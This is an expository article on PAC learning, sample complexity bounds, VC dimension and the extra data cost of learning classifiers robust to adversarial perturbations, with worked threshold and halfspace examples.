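# PAC learning, sample complexity and the data cost of adversarial robustness

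## Learning from examples, with and without an adversary

Computational learning theory is the mathematical study of how programs learn from data. Its main question is how many examples a program needs to reliably make few mistakes on new cases. Most of the field uses a framework called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). PAC learning assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. That assumption fails when an adversary can alter each new case before it reaches the classifier. Researchers have studied for more than a decade what is needed to learn a classifier that remains accurate despite such changes, and whether that includes more data.

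In the standard version of the model, learning with an adversary requires at most a constant factor more examples than learning without one. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved this for the case in which a perfect classifier exists. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved it independently and without that restriction. Older papers correctly show that robustness requires more data under different assumptions.

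### The PAC guarantee

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input x and its label y. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's illustration, x is a medical image, and y is 1 if the image shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not. A classifier is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every possible input. Examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution D, which determines how often each kind of image appears and which label it carries. The learner does not know D. It sees a training set of n examples drawn from D and must then choose a classifier.

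The goal is a classifier with low true error, the probability that it mislabels a fresh draw from D. The learner can only measure the training error, the share of the n training examples that the classifier gets wrong, and the two can differ greatly. A program that memorizes the training set and answers 0 everywhere else has zero training error, whatever its true error. The theory therefore fixes a hypothesis class H before any data arrive. H is the set of classifiers with which the learner is compared, for example all neural networks with a certain architecture. The most obvious learning method, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks a member of H with the lowest training error.

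A class H is PAC learnable if some learner, given n(ε, δ) examples from a distribution D, outputs a classifier whose true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size n(ε, δ) must be finite for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, and the same learner and sample size must work for every D under which some classifier in H makes no errors. The smallest sample size that works is the sample complexity of H. It may depend on ε, δ and H but not on D, so the guarantee is called distribution-free.

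The two tolerances cover different kinds of failure. δ covers the chance of drawing an unrepresentative training set. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of someone learning to judge papayas on an island where 70 percent of them are tasty. There is always some chance that every papaya in the training set tastes bad, in which case the learner may well call all papayas bad and be wrong 70 percent of the time. With five papayas that chance is 0.3⁵, about one in 400, and with ten it is about six in a million.

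ε is for what even a lucky draw leaves out. Valiant pictured an urn with a very large number of marbles, of S types in unknown proportions. No sample of moderate size will reliably contain every type, since a type can be as rare as one likes. A sample can, however, catch types that make up all but a fraction 1/h of the urn, and Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws do so with a failure probability below 1/h. For ten types and h = 100 that comes to about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. The types that the sample misses are together rare, and because the test draws from the same urn, they seldom come up in the test either. This is why a guarantee over all distributions is possible in the first place.

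Valiant's original definition differs a little from the modern one. It used a single parameter, h, for both tolerances, though Valiant remarked that two would be more precise. The learner received only positive examples and, for some classes, could also query an oracle. It also had to run in polynomial time. The definition in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook drops the time limit and sample complexity counts only examples, so a class can have low sample complexity even if learning it is computationally intractable.

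The restriction to a class H is unavoidable. Suppose H contained every possible classifier. Take 2n equally likely inputs and label each by a coin toss. A learner that has seen n examples knows the labels of at most half the inputs. The examples give no information about the other labels, so any prediction on those inputs is wrong with probability 1/2, and the expected error is at least 1/4. This is an average over all labelings, so at least one labeling has an expected error of at least 1/4. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that for this labeling the learner has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

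This result is called the no-free-lunch theorem, and *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives the textbook proof in a form that a computer can check. If there are infinitely many inputs, the argument holds for every n, so no number of examples is enough. The richness of H determines whether it is learnable, and is usually measured by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that H can label in every possible way.

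So far we have assumed the realizable setting, in which some classifier in H is perfect. This is a strong assumption, because two papayas of the same color and softness may taste different, and then no rule based on those two features is perfect. The agnostic setting drops this assumption. D may be any distribution, and the learner must find a classifier whose true error is within ε of the lowest in H, again with probability at least 1 − δ. If the best classifier in H is wrong 12 percent of the time, success at ε = 0.05 means an error of at most 17 percent.

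A proper learner must output a member of H, while an improper learner may output any classifier, typically a majority vote, though its error is still compared with the best achievable in H. Suppose H consists of intervals on a line, each of which labels points inside it 1 and points outside it 0. A majority vote among the intervals from 0 to 10, from 0 to 1 and from 9 to 10 gives label 1 near both ends and label 0 in the middle, which no single interval can do. Improper learning is seldom essential without an adversary, because ERM, a proper learner, succeeds on every PAC-learnable class of binary classifiers. It can be essential with an adversary, as Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro found in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019).

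### A threshold on a line

Thresholds on the real line are about the simplest infinite class. For example, a blood test might return one number, where patients at or above some cut-off t have a condition and the rest are healthy. Each classifier in H has a cut-off a and labels readings of at least a as 1 and lower readings as 0. The classifier with a = t is perfect, so the setting is realizable. The learner knows neither t nor the distribution of readings.

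Suppose the learner puts its cut-off at the smallest positive reading in the training set, or labels everything 0 if there are no positive readings. Every positive reading is at least t, so the cut-off never falls below t, and the learner mislabels only sick patients whose readings lie between t and the cut-off. The true error is the probability that a patient's reading falls in that gap.

Now start at t and move right until the stretch behind has probability ε. If all the sick patients together have probability below ε, the error cannot exceed ε and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, a single training reading in this stretch is enough: it pulls the learner's cut-off into the stretch, and the gap then has probability at most ε. The learner fails only if all n readings miss. Each one misses with probability 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so

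probability of failure ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

The second step holds because 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε). The right-hand side is at most δ when n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, this lower bound on n is about 59.9, so 60 examples suffice.

If the readings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and t = 40, the critical stretch runs from 40 to 45, and 60 readings all miss it with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. With a different spread, the stretch would be wider or narrower, but 60 readings would still be enough. The number of readings needed depends more on accuracy than on confidence. Tightening ε from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it fivefold, to 300, while tightening δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it only to 139.

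Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a slightly weaker bound, ln(2/δ)/ε, for any learner in this class that makes no training errors. Such a learner can put its cut-off anywhere between the largest negative and the smallest positive reading, so the proof must allow for errors on both sides of t. At ε = δ = 0.05, this bound is 74 examples, 14 more than the stronger bound.

### Adversarial examples and robust error

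This guarantee does not help if someone slightly changes a reading after training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a picture of a panda and an altered copy, which can look identical to the human eye even though the network names the wrong animal for the copy. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, by changing each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On handwritten digits, they let each pixel change by a quarter of its range, and one kind of network misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. Its error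 on unaltered digits was about 1 percent. They explain this mostly by the way small changes add up across many pixels. If a classifier adds up 10,000 weighted pixel values, then moving every pixel by 0.01, up or down to match the sign of its weight, shifts the total by 100 times the average magnitude of the weights. Random noise of the same size largely cancels out.

To make a learning problem of this, one has to say what the adversary may do. The usual device is a perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x at test time. For images, U(x) is often the set of all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than some small amount. The robust error of a classifier h is then

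R(h) = the probability, over (x, y) from D, that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x).

Robust error averages over examples and takes the worst case over perturbations, so x counts as an error if h mislabels even one z in U(x). If U(x) contains only x, robust error and true error are equal. The learner knows U and trains on clean examples. Learning from data that an adversary has corrupted is a separate problem.

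The earlier definitions carry over almost word for word when robust error replaces true error. In Montasser and colleagues' version, the robustly realizable setting assumes that some classifier in H has zero robust error, and the learner must achieve robust error of at most ε. In the agnostic setting, the learner's robust error must be within ε of the lowest in H. As before, the learner must meet the requirement for each setting with probability at least 1 − δ for every permitted D.

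Under a second definition of robustness, h errs on an altered input z only if it disagrees with the true label of z, which may differ from the label of the original input. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) compares the two definitions and shows that a classifier can be robust under one but not the other.

The robust counterpart of ERM is robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). It chooses the classifier in H with the fewest robust errors on the training set, where a training example counts as an error if any z in U(x) gets the wrong label. For a large neural network this is out of reach as an exact computation, and practitioners use adversarial training, which Montasser describes as a heuristic for RERM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a minimum over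 a maximum:

minimize, over the network's weights, the average over (x, y) of the maximum, over z in U(x), of the loss at (z, y).

The loss is a smooth substitute for the number of errors. For each training image, the procedure first simulates an attack by changing the image in several small steps that raise the loss, moving it back into U(x) whenever a step takes it outside. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

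The quality of this approximation depends on how close the attacking step comes to finding the worst z. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. This is decent evidence that gradient-based search seldom misses a much worse point, although they acknowledge that it cannot rule out an isolated one.

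The attacker's choice of z matters. In digit experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error on altered images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86 percent or higher. Adversarial training and its variants are still the most widely used defenses, according to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026).

### The same threshold against an adversary

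In the blood test example, suppose an adversary can shift any reading by up to r in either direction, so that U(x) is the interval from x − r to x + r. If no patient's unaltered reading lies within r of the true cut-off t, the classifier with cut-off t still labels every patient correctly after any permitted shift, so the problem is robustly realizable.

The old learner now does badly. Suppose t = 40 and r = 10, with readings spread evenly over the ranges 0 to 30 and 50 to 120. With plenty of data, the learner puts its cut-off at the smallest positive reading, just above 50. The adversary can then push any reading between 50 and 60 below the cut-off. Patients with those readings are 10 percent of the population, so the robust error stays at 10 percent or more however many examples the learner gets.

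The repair is to place the cut-off at s − r, where s is the smallest positive reading. Sick patients have readings above t + r, so s − r is above t. Healthy patients have readings below t − r, so no shift of size r can carry them up to the cut-off. Such a shift can cause a sick patient with reading x to be misclassified only if x − r is below s − r, which means x is below s.

The new rule therefore makes robust errors on exactly the sick patients whose readings are lower than every positive reading in the training set. The errors in the ordinary problem were on the same patients, so the same calculation applies. The learner fails with probability at most e^(−εn), and 60 examples suffice for ε = δ = 0.05. The new rule is proper, and it is a case of RERM because it makes no robust errors on the training set.

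This argument depends on the empty margin around t. If the readings are instead spread evenly from 0 to 100, with t = 40 and r = 10 as before, the adversary can push any reading between 30 and 50 across the true cut-off. The classifier that was perfect in the ordinary problem then has a robust error of 20 percent, and no other cut-off does better. This error comes from the adversary's reach, so more data will not reduce it, although the drop in accuracy is easy to mistake for a shortage of examples. Under the agnostic definition, the learner therefore only has to get within ε of 20 percent.

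Thresholds can be learned robustly without extra examples because the most damaging shift does not depend on the classifier. It is always r downward for a sick patient and r upward for a healthy one, wherever the cut-off is. A learner could therefore move every training reading to its worst position in advance and then solve an ordinary threshold problem on the moved readings. In richer classes, two classifiers can fail at different points of the same U(x), and then no single altered input can represent the whole set. Montasser and colleagues point out that robust learning cannot, in general, be recast as ordinary supervised learning with a modified class or loss. Moving the readings in advance does not work for such a class, which leaves open whether a learner needs more examples than it would without the adversary.

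## How much data ordinary learning needs

The argument that gave a sample size of ln(1/δ)/ε for thresholds used the order of points on a line, and most classes have no such order. For a general class, the number of examples needed depends on how many different ways its classifiers can label a sample. The resulting bounds are the baseline for deciding whether learning with an adversary requires more examples.

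### Finite classes

Suppose H is finite and contains a perfect classifier, and the learner runs ERM, so that it outputs some member of H with no training errors. Call a classifier bad if its true error exceeds ε. The learner can fail only if at least one bad classifier gets all n training examples right. For any particular bad classifier this has probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn), as in the threshold argument. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, a fact called the union bound, and H has at most |H| bad members. Hence

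probability of failure ≤ |H| e^(−εn),

which is at most δ once

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives this short proof, which works for every distribution and every learner that makes no training errors.

The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. If the blood test reports whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 102 different thresholds, and at ε = δ = 0.05 the bound is 153 examples. If it reports thousandths, there are 100,002 thresholds and the bound rises to 291. With real-valued readings the bound is infinite, although 60 examples are enough at any precision. The bound is loose because the union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all the classifiers as if no two ever failed together, whereas neighboring thresholds agree on almost every reading and mostly do fail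 together.

### Shattering and the VC dimension

A better count ignores differences between classifiers that no sample would reveal. H shatters a set of points if its classifiers can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters, or infinite if H shatters sets of every size. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who developed the idea around 1970.

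Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can give a single reading either label, but no threshold gives label 1 to the lower of two readings and label 0 to the higher. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval can contain both, neither or either one of two points, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. By the same reasoning, unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s, so the class of all finite unions of intervals has infinite VC dimension.

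In a space with k coordinates, a halfspace consists of the points x with w·x + b ≥ 0, for some weights w and offset b. Halfspaces classify points by cutting the space in two with a flat boundary, and their VC dimension is k + 1. To shatter k + 1 points, take the origin and the k points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. Write the desired labels as +1 and −1. Let b be the label of the origin, and let each weight be the label of the corresponding point minus b. Then w·x + b equals the desired label at all k + 1 points.

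Halfspaces in k dimensions cannot produce every labeling of any set of k + 2 points. For any such points xᵢ, there are numbers aᵢ, not all zero, with Σaᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σaᵢ = 0, because these are only k + 1 linear equations in k + 2 unknowns. If a halfspace w·x + b ≥ 0 gave label 1 to every point with positive aᵢ and label 0 to every point with negative aᵢ, no product aᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) would be negative, and those with negative aᵢ would be strictly positive, so their sum would be positive. But the sum equals w·Σaᵢxᵢ + bΣaᵢ, which is zero. In the plane, for example, no straight line separates two opposite corners of a square from the other two.

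A finite class has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, because shattering d points takes 2^d classifiers, and it is often much smaller. Blumer and colleagues give the example of linear classifiers on k yes-or-no features. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) of them, so the finite-class bound grows with k², while the VC dimension is at most k + 1. For 100 features, ln|H| is at least 3,431 and the VC dimension is at most 101.

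### Counting labelings instead of classifiers

A class with a small VC dimension produces few labelings on any sample. The Sauer–Shelah lemma makes this exact: if H has VC dimension d, then on any m ≥ d points its classifiers produce at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d) ≤ (em/d)^d

different labelings, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m points. On 100 points, intervals produce 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 labelings, exactly the number in the lemma, out of about 10³⁰ conceivable ones.

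The proof removes one point, x, and uses induction. By the induction hypothesis, the lemma bounds the number of labelings of the other m − 1 points with dimension d. Some of these labelings extend to x in both ways, so they must be counted twice. The labelings that extend both ways have VC dimension at most d − 1, because if they shattered a set A, H would shatter A together with x. The total for (m, d) is therefore at most the total for (m − 1, d) plus the total for (m − 1, d − 1), and the binomial sum follows by Pascal's rule.

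This number can't directly replace |H| in the union bound, because a classifier's true error depends on all inputs and the lemma covers only finitely many. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this by introducing an imaginary second sample of n examples. Suppose some classifier has no errors on the real sample although its true error exceeds ε. If n is at least 2/ε, that classifier makes at least εn/2 errors on the second sample with probability above 1/2. The probability of failure is therefore at most twice the probability that some classifier in H makes no errors on the first n of 2n examples and at least εn/2 errors on the rest.

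That event depends only on how H labels 2n points. Fix the points and one labeling, and shuffle the 2n examples at random. Each error has at most an even chance of joining the earlier ones in the second half, so all of them land there with probability at most 2^(−εn/2). A union bound over the labelings gives

probability of failure ≤ 2 (2en/d)^d · 2^(−εn/2).

The exponential term eventually outweighs the polynomial one. Solving for n, Blumer and colleagues found that it is enough to have

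n ≥ max{ (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) }.

Up to a constant factor, this is (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. The factor log(1/ε) comes from the n in (2en/d)^d, because the number of labelings grows with the sample. The bound applies to any learner that outputs a member of H with no training errors. It also shows that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable, apart from some contrived classes that break technical conditions.

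For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 82,800 examples. Because it is general, it can give far more than necessary, even in easy cases. For thresholds at ε = δ = 0.05, it gives 1,284 examples, though the direct argument shows that 60 are enough.

### Why far fewer examples will not do

Rare inputs account for part of the data requirement. Suppose two classifiers in H agree on a common input and disagree on a rare one, which has probability ε. The learner cannot tell which classifier is right until the rare input appears in the sample. A sample of n examples misses it with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so any learner needs about ln(1/δ)/ε examples to reduce that probability to δ.

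The dependence on d is harder to prove. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, took d points that H shatters, gave one of them probability 1 − 8ε, and split the remaining 8ε equally among the other d − 1. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the heavy point has probability 92 percent and each of the nine light points just under 0.9 percent. The heavy point uses up draws, so a sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples contains on average only (d − 1)/4 draws of light points, and there is a fair chance the learner misses at least half of the light points.

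Because H shatters the points, the labels of the missed ones could be random, and the learner would get half of those wrong on average, as in the no-free-lunch theorem. That is at least a quarter of the light points, or an average error of at least 2ε. A learner that gets the heavy point right cannot have an error above 8ε, so its error must exceed ε with probability greater than 1/7 to average 2ε. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues combined this with a bound on the chance of missing half the light points and concluded that for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, no learner succeeds with fewer than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples. The result covers improper learners, randomized learners and learners with unlimited computing power. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) later improved the constant by a factor of 8/3, to 1/12.

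Together, the lower bounds are of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. At d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, the larger of them requires 456 examples, far below the upper bound of 82,800. Much of the difference comes from the constants, which nobody had tried very hard to improve. Theorists were interested in the remaining factor of log(1/ε), because better constants could not remove it.

### Removing the logarithm

ERM alone cannot remove the factor of ln(1/ε) from the sample bound. Take 500 equally likely inputs, and let H contain every classifier that gives label 1 to at most ten of them, so that d = 10. Suppose the true label is always 0. An ERM rule may then give label 1 to ten inputs it has not seen, so its error is guaranteed to be at most 1 percent only if the sample leaves at most five inputs unseen. Once most inputs have been seen, most draws are repeats, so this takes about 500 ln 100, or 2,300, draws.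 The same calculation for general d and ε gives (d/2ε) ln(1/ε). Lower-bound proofs routinely use a class much like this one, according to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024).

A sensible rule would avoid the problem here by answering 0 on unseen inputs. But Larsen (2022) notes in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that for some other classes, every proper learner needs the extra factor.

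Majority votes avoid this problem, using an idea that Hans Simon published in 2015. ERM trains two classifiers on separate blocks of m examples. If the first is wrong on a region of probability p, about pm examples of the second block fall in that region, and the second classifier labels all of them correctly. Inside the region it has in effect trained on pm examples, so the classical bound limits its error there to about (d/pm) log(pm/d). Multiplying by p shows that both classifiers are wrong at once with probability at most about (d/m) log(pm/d). Since p is itself at most about (d/m) log(m/d), the logarithmic factor shrinks from log(m/d) to about log log(m/d). A majority vote of three such classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them are, so the smaller bound applies to it too.

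Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed what remained of the logarithmic factor. The learner trains on overlapping subsets, constructed recursively, and takes a majority vote. It needs only on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, but a training set of 16,384 examples requires 2,187 subsets. Larsen then proved that bagging, a standard heuristic from 1996, does equally well. Bagging draws each subset at random from the training set, with replacement, and about 270 subsets suffice for the same training set at δ = 0.01. *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025) reaches the optimal rate while giving ERM only 550d points at a time, or 5,500 for d = 10.

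The simplest candidate was a vote among three classifiers, each trained on its own third of the data. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) proved in *Majority-of-Three* that the vote's average error is of the optimal order, d/n, and conjectured that its error is also optimal with high probability. An algorithm can have the first property without the second. An older method, the one-inclusion graph algorithm, has an average error of at most d/(n + 1), but for some classes its error reaches the order of d/(δn) with probability δ, which is roughly a hundred times the average when δ = 0.01.

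In June 2026, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the vote is at most

10⁷ · (d + log(1/δ))/n.

Earlier work had bounded the average size of the region where two of the classifiers are both wrong. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy also bounded all the higher moments of that size, which rules out rare but large overlaps. Keeping the three blocks separate matters because Simon's version trained on nested blocks, and Aden-Ali and colleagues had shown that its remaining doubly logarithmic factor cannot be removed.

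The constant 10⁷ is a by-product of a short proof and is a poor guide to how the vote behaves. With that constant, however, the bound is 14.6 billion examples at d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, so the 1989 bound is still the better guarantee at any realistic accuracy. The newer results establish how the sample size grows, and by that measure a robust learner matches an ordinary one if it needs (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples up to a constant factor.

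### When no classifier is perfect

Learning takes many more examples in the agnostic setting, because a single training error no longer rules a classifier out. A classifier that errs 1 percent of the time can be distinguished from a perfect one by its first mistake, which takes about 100 examples to appear. Distinguishing a classifier that errs 50 percent of the time from one that errs 51 percent of the time requires estimating both rates. The measured error on n examples fluctuates by about 1/(2√n), which falls to 1 percent only at n = 2,500. In general, estimating an error rate to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

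ERM needs such estimates for all of H together, because it chooses among the classifiers after seeing the data. This property, called uniform convergence, means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the training error of every classifier in H is close to its true error. Suppose the two differ by at most ε/2 throughout H. Then the classifier that ERM picks has a true error at most ε/2 above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best classifier in H, whose training error is at most ε/2 above its own true error. The true error of ERM's classifier is therefore at most ε above the lowest in H.

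About (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough for agnostic learning, with no extra logarithmic factor. Hanneke and colleagues explain that a matching lower bound holds even for improper learners, so ERM is optimal by this measure. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, this gives about 146,000 examples, compared with 1,460 in the realizable setting.

That comparison exaggerates the jump, because the factor 1/ε² belongs to problems where even the best classifier errs often. Let L* be the lowest true error in H. A classifier with error L* makes about L*n training errors, give or take √(L*n), so its measured error rate fluctuates by only √(L*/n). Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, constructed a learner whose true error is at most

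L* + C · ( √(L*(d + log(1/δ))/n) + (d + log(1/δ))/n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. A lower bound of the same form holds for every learner. Asking for an excess error of ε and solving for n gives, up to constants,

n ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) · (L*/ε² + 1/ε).

If L* is no larger than ε, the number of examples needed is of the same order as in the realizable setting. As L* grows, the 1/ε² term dominates.

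ERM does not quite achieve this. Hanneke and colleagues proved that every proper learner, including ERM, can have an excess error larger by a factor of √ln(1/L*) over a wide range of L*. Their own improper learner avoided this factor but left several logarithms in the last term of the bound, which Mathiasen and colleagues removed in August 2026. Their method starts by predicting one hidden label when all the others are known. The two possible completions of the label sequence are neighboring corners of a cube with one dimension per example, and the learner decides in advance which end of each edge to predict. Mathiasen and colleagues proved that these choices can be made so that, over all positions of the hidden label, the learner makes only a few more errors than the best classifier in H. The result bounds how much data is needed, but the method is hardly practical to run because the cube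 has 2ⁿ corners for n examples.

With constants omitted throughout, the rates compare as follows.

| Setting | Learner | Order of n | At d = 10, ε = δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizable | Any ERM | (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε | 5,070 |
| Realizable | Majority of three ERMs | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε | 1,460 |
| Agnostic, L* = 12 percent | Mathiasen and colleagues | (d + ln(1/δ))(L*/ε² + 1/ε) | 19,000 |
| Agnostic, any L* | ERM | (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² | 146,000 |

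The factor 1/ε² can arise even when labels are not random. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where every input has one fixed label but no classifier in H need be perfect. If two classifiers in H can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs, as two thresholds on the real line can, the number of examples needed still grows with 1/ε². This is because a learner that sees each input at most once cannot tell coin tosses from fixed labels that vary erratically over many inputs. If any two classifiers disagree on at most K inputs, memorizing the labels helps, and for a fixed d the number of examples needed falls to about K^(1/3)/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

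### Where the bounds stop being informative

All these rates are for the worst-case distribution. Suppose half of the patients in the blood test have a reading of 20 and are healthy, and the other half have a reading of 80 and are sick. Eight examples include both readings with probability above 99 percent, and a threshold between the two then classifies every patient correctly. The general threshold bound at ε = δ = 0.01 is 461 examples. An adversary could therefore greatly increase the number of examples needed for one particular distribution without changing the worst case.

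The bounds also assume that test inputs come from the training distribution. In the construction of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, a learner may mislabel low-probability points it never saw, as long as their total probability is at most ε. Someone who picks the test inputs can pick only those points, raising the error from, say, 1 percent to 100 percent.

The rates also don't account for computing time. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues discuss formulas that join a fixed number k of conditions by "or", where each condition is an "and" of yes-or-no variables. With v variables, the VC dimension grows in proportion to v, but the best efficient algorithm they knew of needed a number of examples that grows with v^k. For three conditions and 100 variables, even without an adversary, that is 10,000 times as many examples as learning would require if computing time were unlimited.

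For large neural networks, VC bounds are often too loose to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues recall experiments published in 2016 in which deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly even when the labels were random. If a class of networks can fit every labeling of its 50,000 training images, it shatters them, and its VC dimension is at least 50,000. The ratio (d + log(1/δ))/n is then above 1, so it guarantees nothing as a bound on the error. Uniform convergence also fails, because whatever the true labels are, the class contains networks that fit the training images and are wrong on most others.

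These networks still predict well when trained on real labels. This does not contradict the lower bounds, which show only that some distribution is hard to learn, and photographs with their usual labels need not follow that distribution. Explaining the networks' accuracy requires something the VC dimension does not measure, such as the structure of the images or which network training finds among the many that fit the data.

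## When minimizing robust training error works, and a class where it fails

Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM) succeeds if each classifier's robust error on the training set is close to its true robust error. This holds for any finite class given enough data, because the union bound from ordinary learning applies unchanged to robust errors, whatever the perturbation sets are. A finite class therefore needs no more examples than the bound without an adversary requires.

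If H is infinite, we can count the patterns of robust errors its classifiers make on a sample, instead of the classifiers themselves. The robust loss class contains one function for each h in H, equal to 1 on labeled examples where h makes a robust error and 0 on the rest. Its VC dimension, d_U, is the size of the largest set of labeled examples on which H produces every possible pattern of robust errors. The argument with an imaginary second sample works for these patterns as it did for labelings, so RERM needs about (d_U ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the robustly realizable setting and (d_U + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic one.

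If U(x) contains only x, then d_U equals d, because a classifier's errors on labeled examples determine its labels. With larger perturbation sets, d_U can be larger or smaller than d. Montasser and colleagues give an example where the adversary makes learning easier. Let H contain every classifier on an infinite set of inputs, so that d is infinite, and let the adversary replace any input with any other. The adversary can then make any classifier that uses both labels wrong on every example. Only the two constant classifiers can do better, and if one of them is perfect, a single example is enough to identify it.

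### Cases where the robust loss class stays small

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that halfspaces have the same VC dimension with and without an adversary. Suppose the adversary can move an input by a distance of up to r. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the halfspace predict the sign of w·x + b, with w and b scaled so that w has length 1. The most damaging move goes straight toward the boundary and lowers y(w·x + b) by r. The halfspace is therefore robustly correct on (x, y) exactly when y(w·x + b) > r.

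The proof that d_U is at most k + 1 extends the one for ordinary halfspaces. For any k + 2 labeled examples there are numbers aᵢ, not all zero, such that Σaᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) = 0 for every w and b. We can assume Σaᵢ is at least zero, flipping all the signs if necessary. Suppose some halfspace were robustly correct on the examples with positive aᵢ but not on any with negative aᵢ. Then aᵢ(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − r) would be positive whenever aᵢ is positive and at least zero whenever aᵢ is negative, so the sum over all examples would be positive. But that sum equals −rΣaᵢ, which is at most zero, so no halfspace produces this pattern.

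The result holds for every norm commonly used to limit perturbations. The dimension even falls if the adversary can change some coordinates without limit. On images with 784 pixels, an adversary with full control of 100 pixels lowers the dimension from 785 to 685, because it can make any halfspace that gives weight to those pixels misclassify every example.

Small perturbation sets also keep d_U under control, for any class. If each U(x) contains at most N inputs, then n examples involve at most nN inputs. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H labels these in at most (enN/d)^d ways, and the labeling determines the robust errors. Producing all 2ⁿ patterns therefore requires

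2ⁿ ≤ (enN/d)^d,

which limits n to the order of d log N. For d = 10, the inequality allows at most 153 examples when N is a thousand and 260 when N is a million. Idan Attias, Aryeh Kontorovich and Yishay Mansour proved a bound of this form, on which Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, later built.

Even with the logarithm, the bound is large for images. If the adversary can raise or lower each of 784 pixels by one step, N is 3⁷⁸⁴ and log₂ N is about 1,243, so the bound on d_U is more than a thousand times d. If pixels can take any real value, N is infinite and the bound is useless.

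Other bounds depend on the size of a classifier's weights instead of a count of patterns. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise. Flip a coin for each of n examples, record +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose values correlate best with the flips. The average of this best correlation is the Rademacher complexity. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true robust loss of every classifier in H exceeds its training value by at most

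2 · (Rademacher complexity of the robust losses) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

*Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) analyzes linear classifiers when the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r. The attack lowers the score y(w·x) by r‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. This reduction is the same for every input, so in the Rademacher complexity it is multiplied only by the average of the n coin flips, which is typically about 1/√n in size. The complexity of the scores therefore rises by at most r/√n times the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class.

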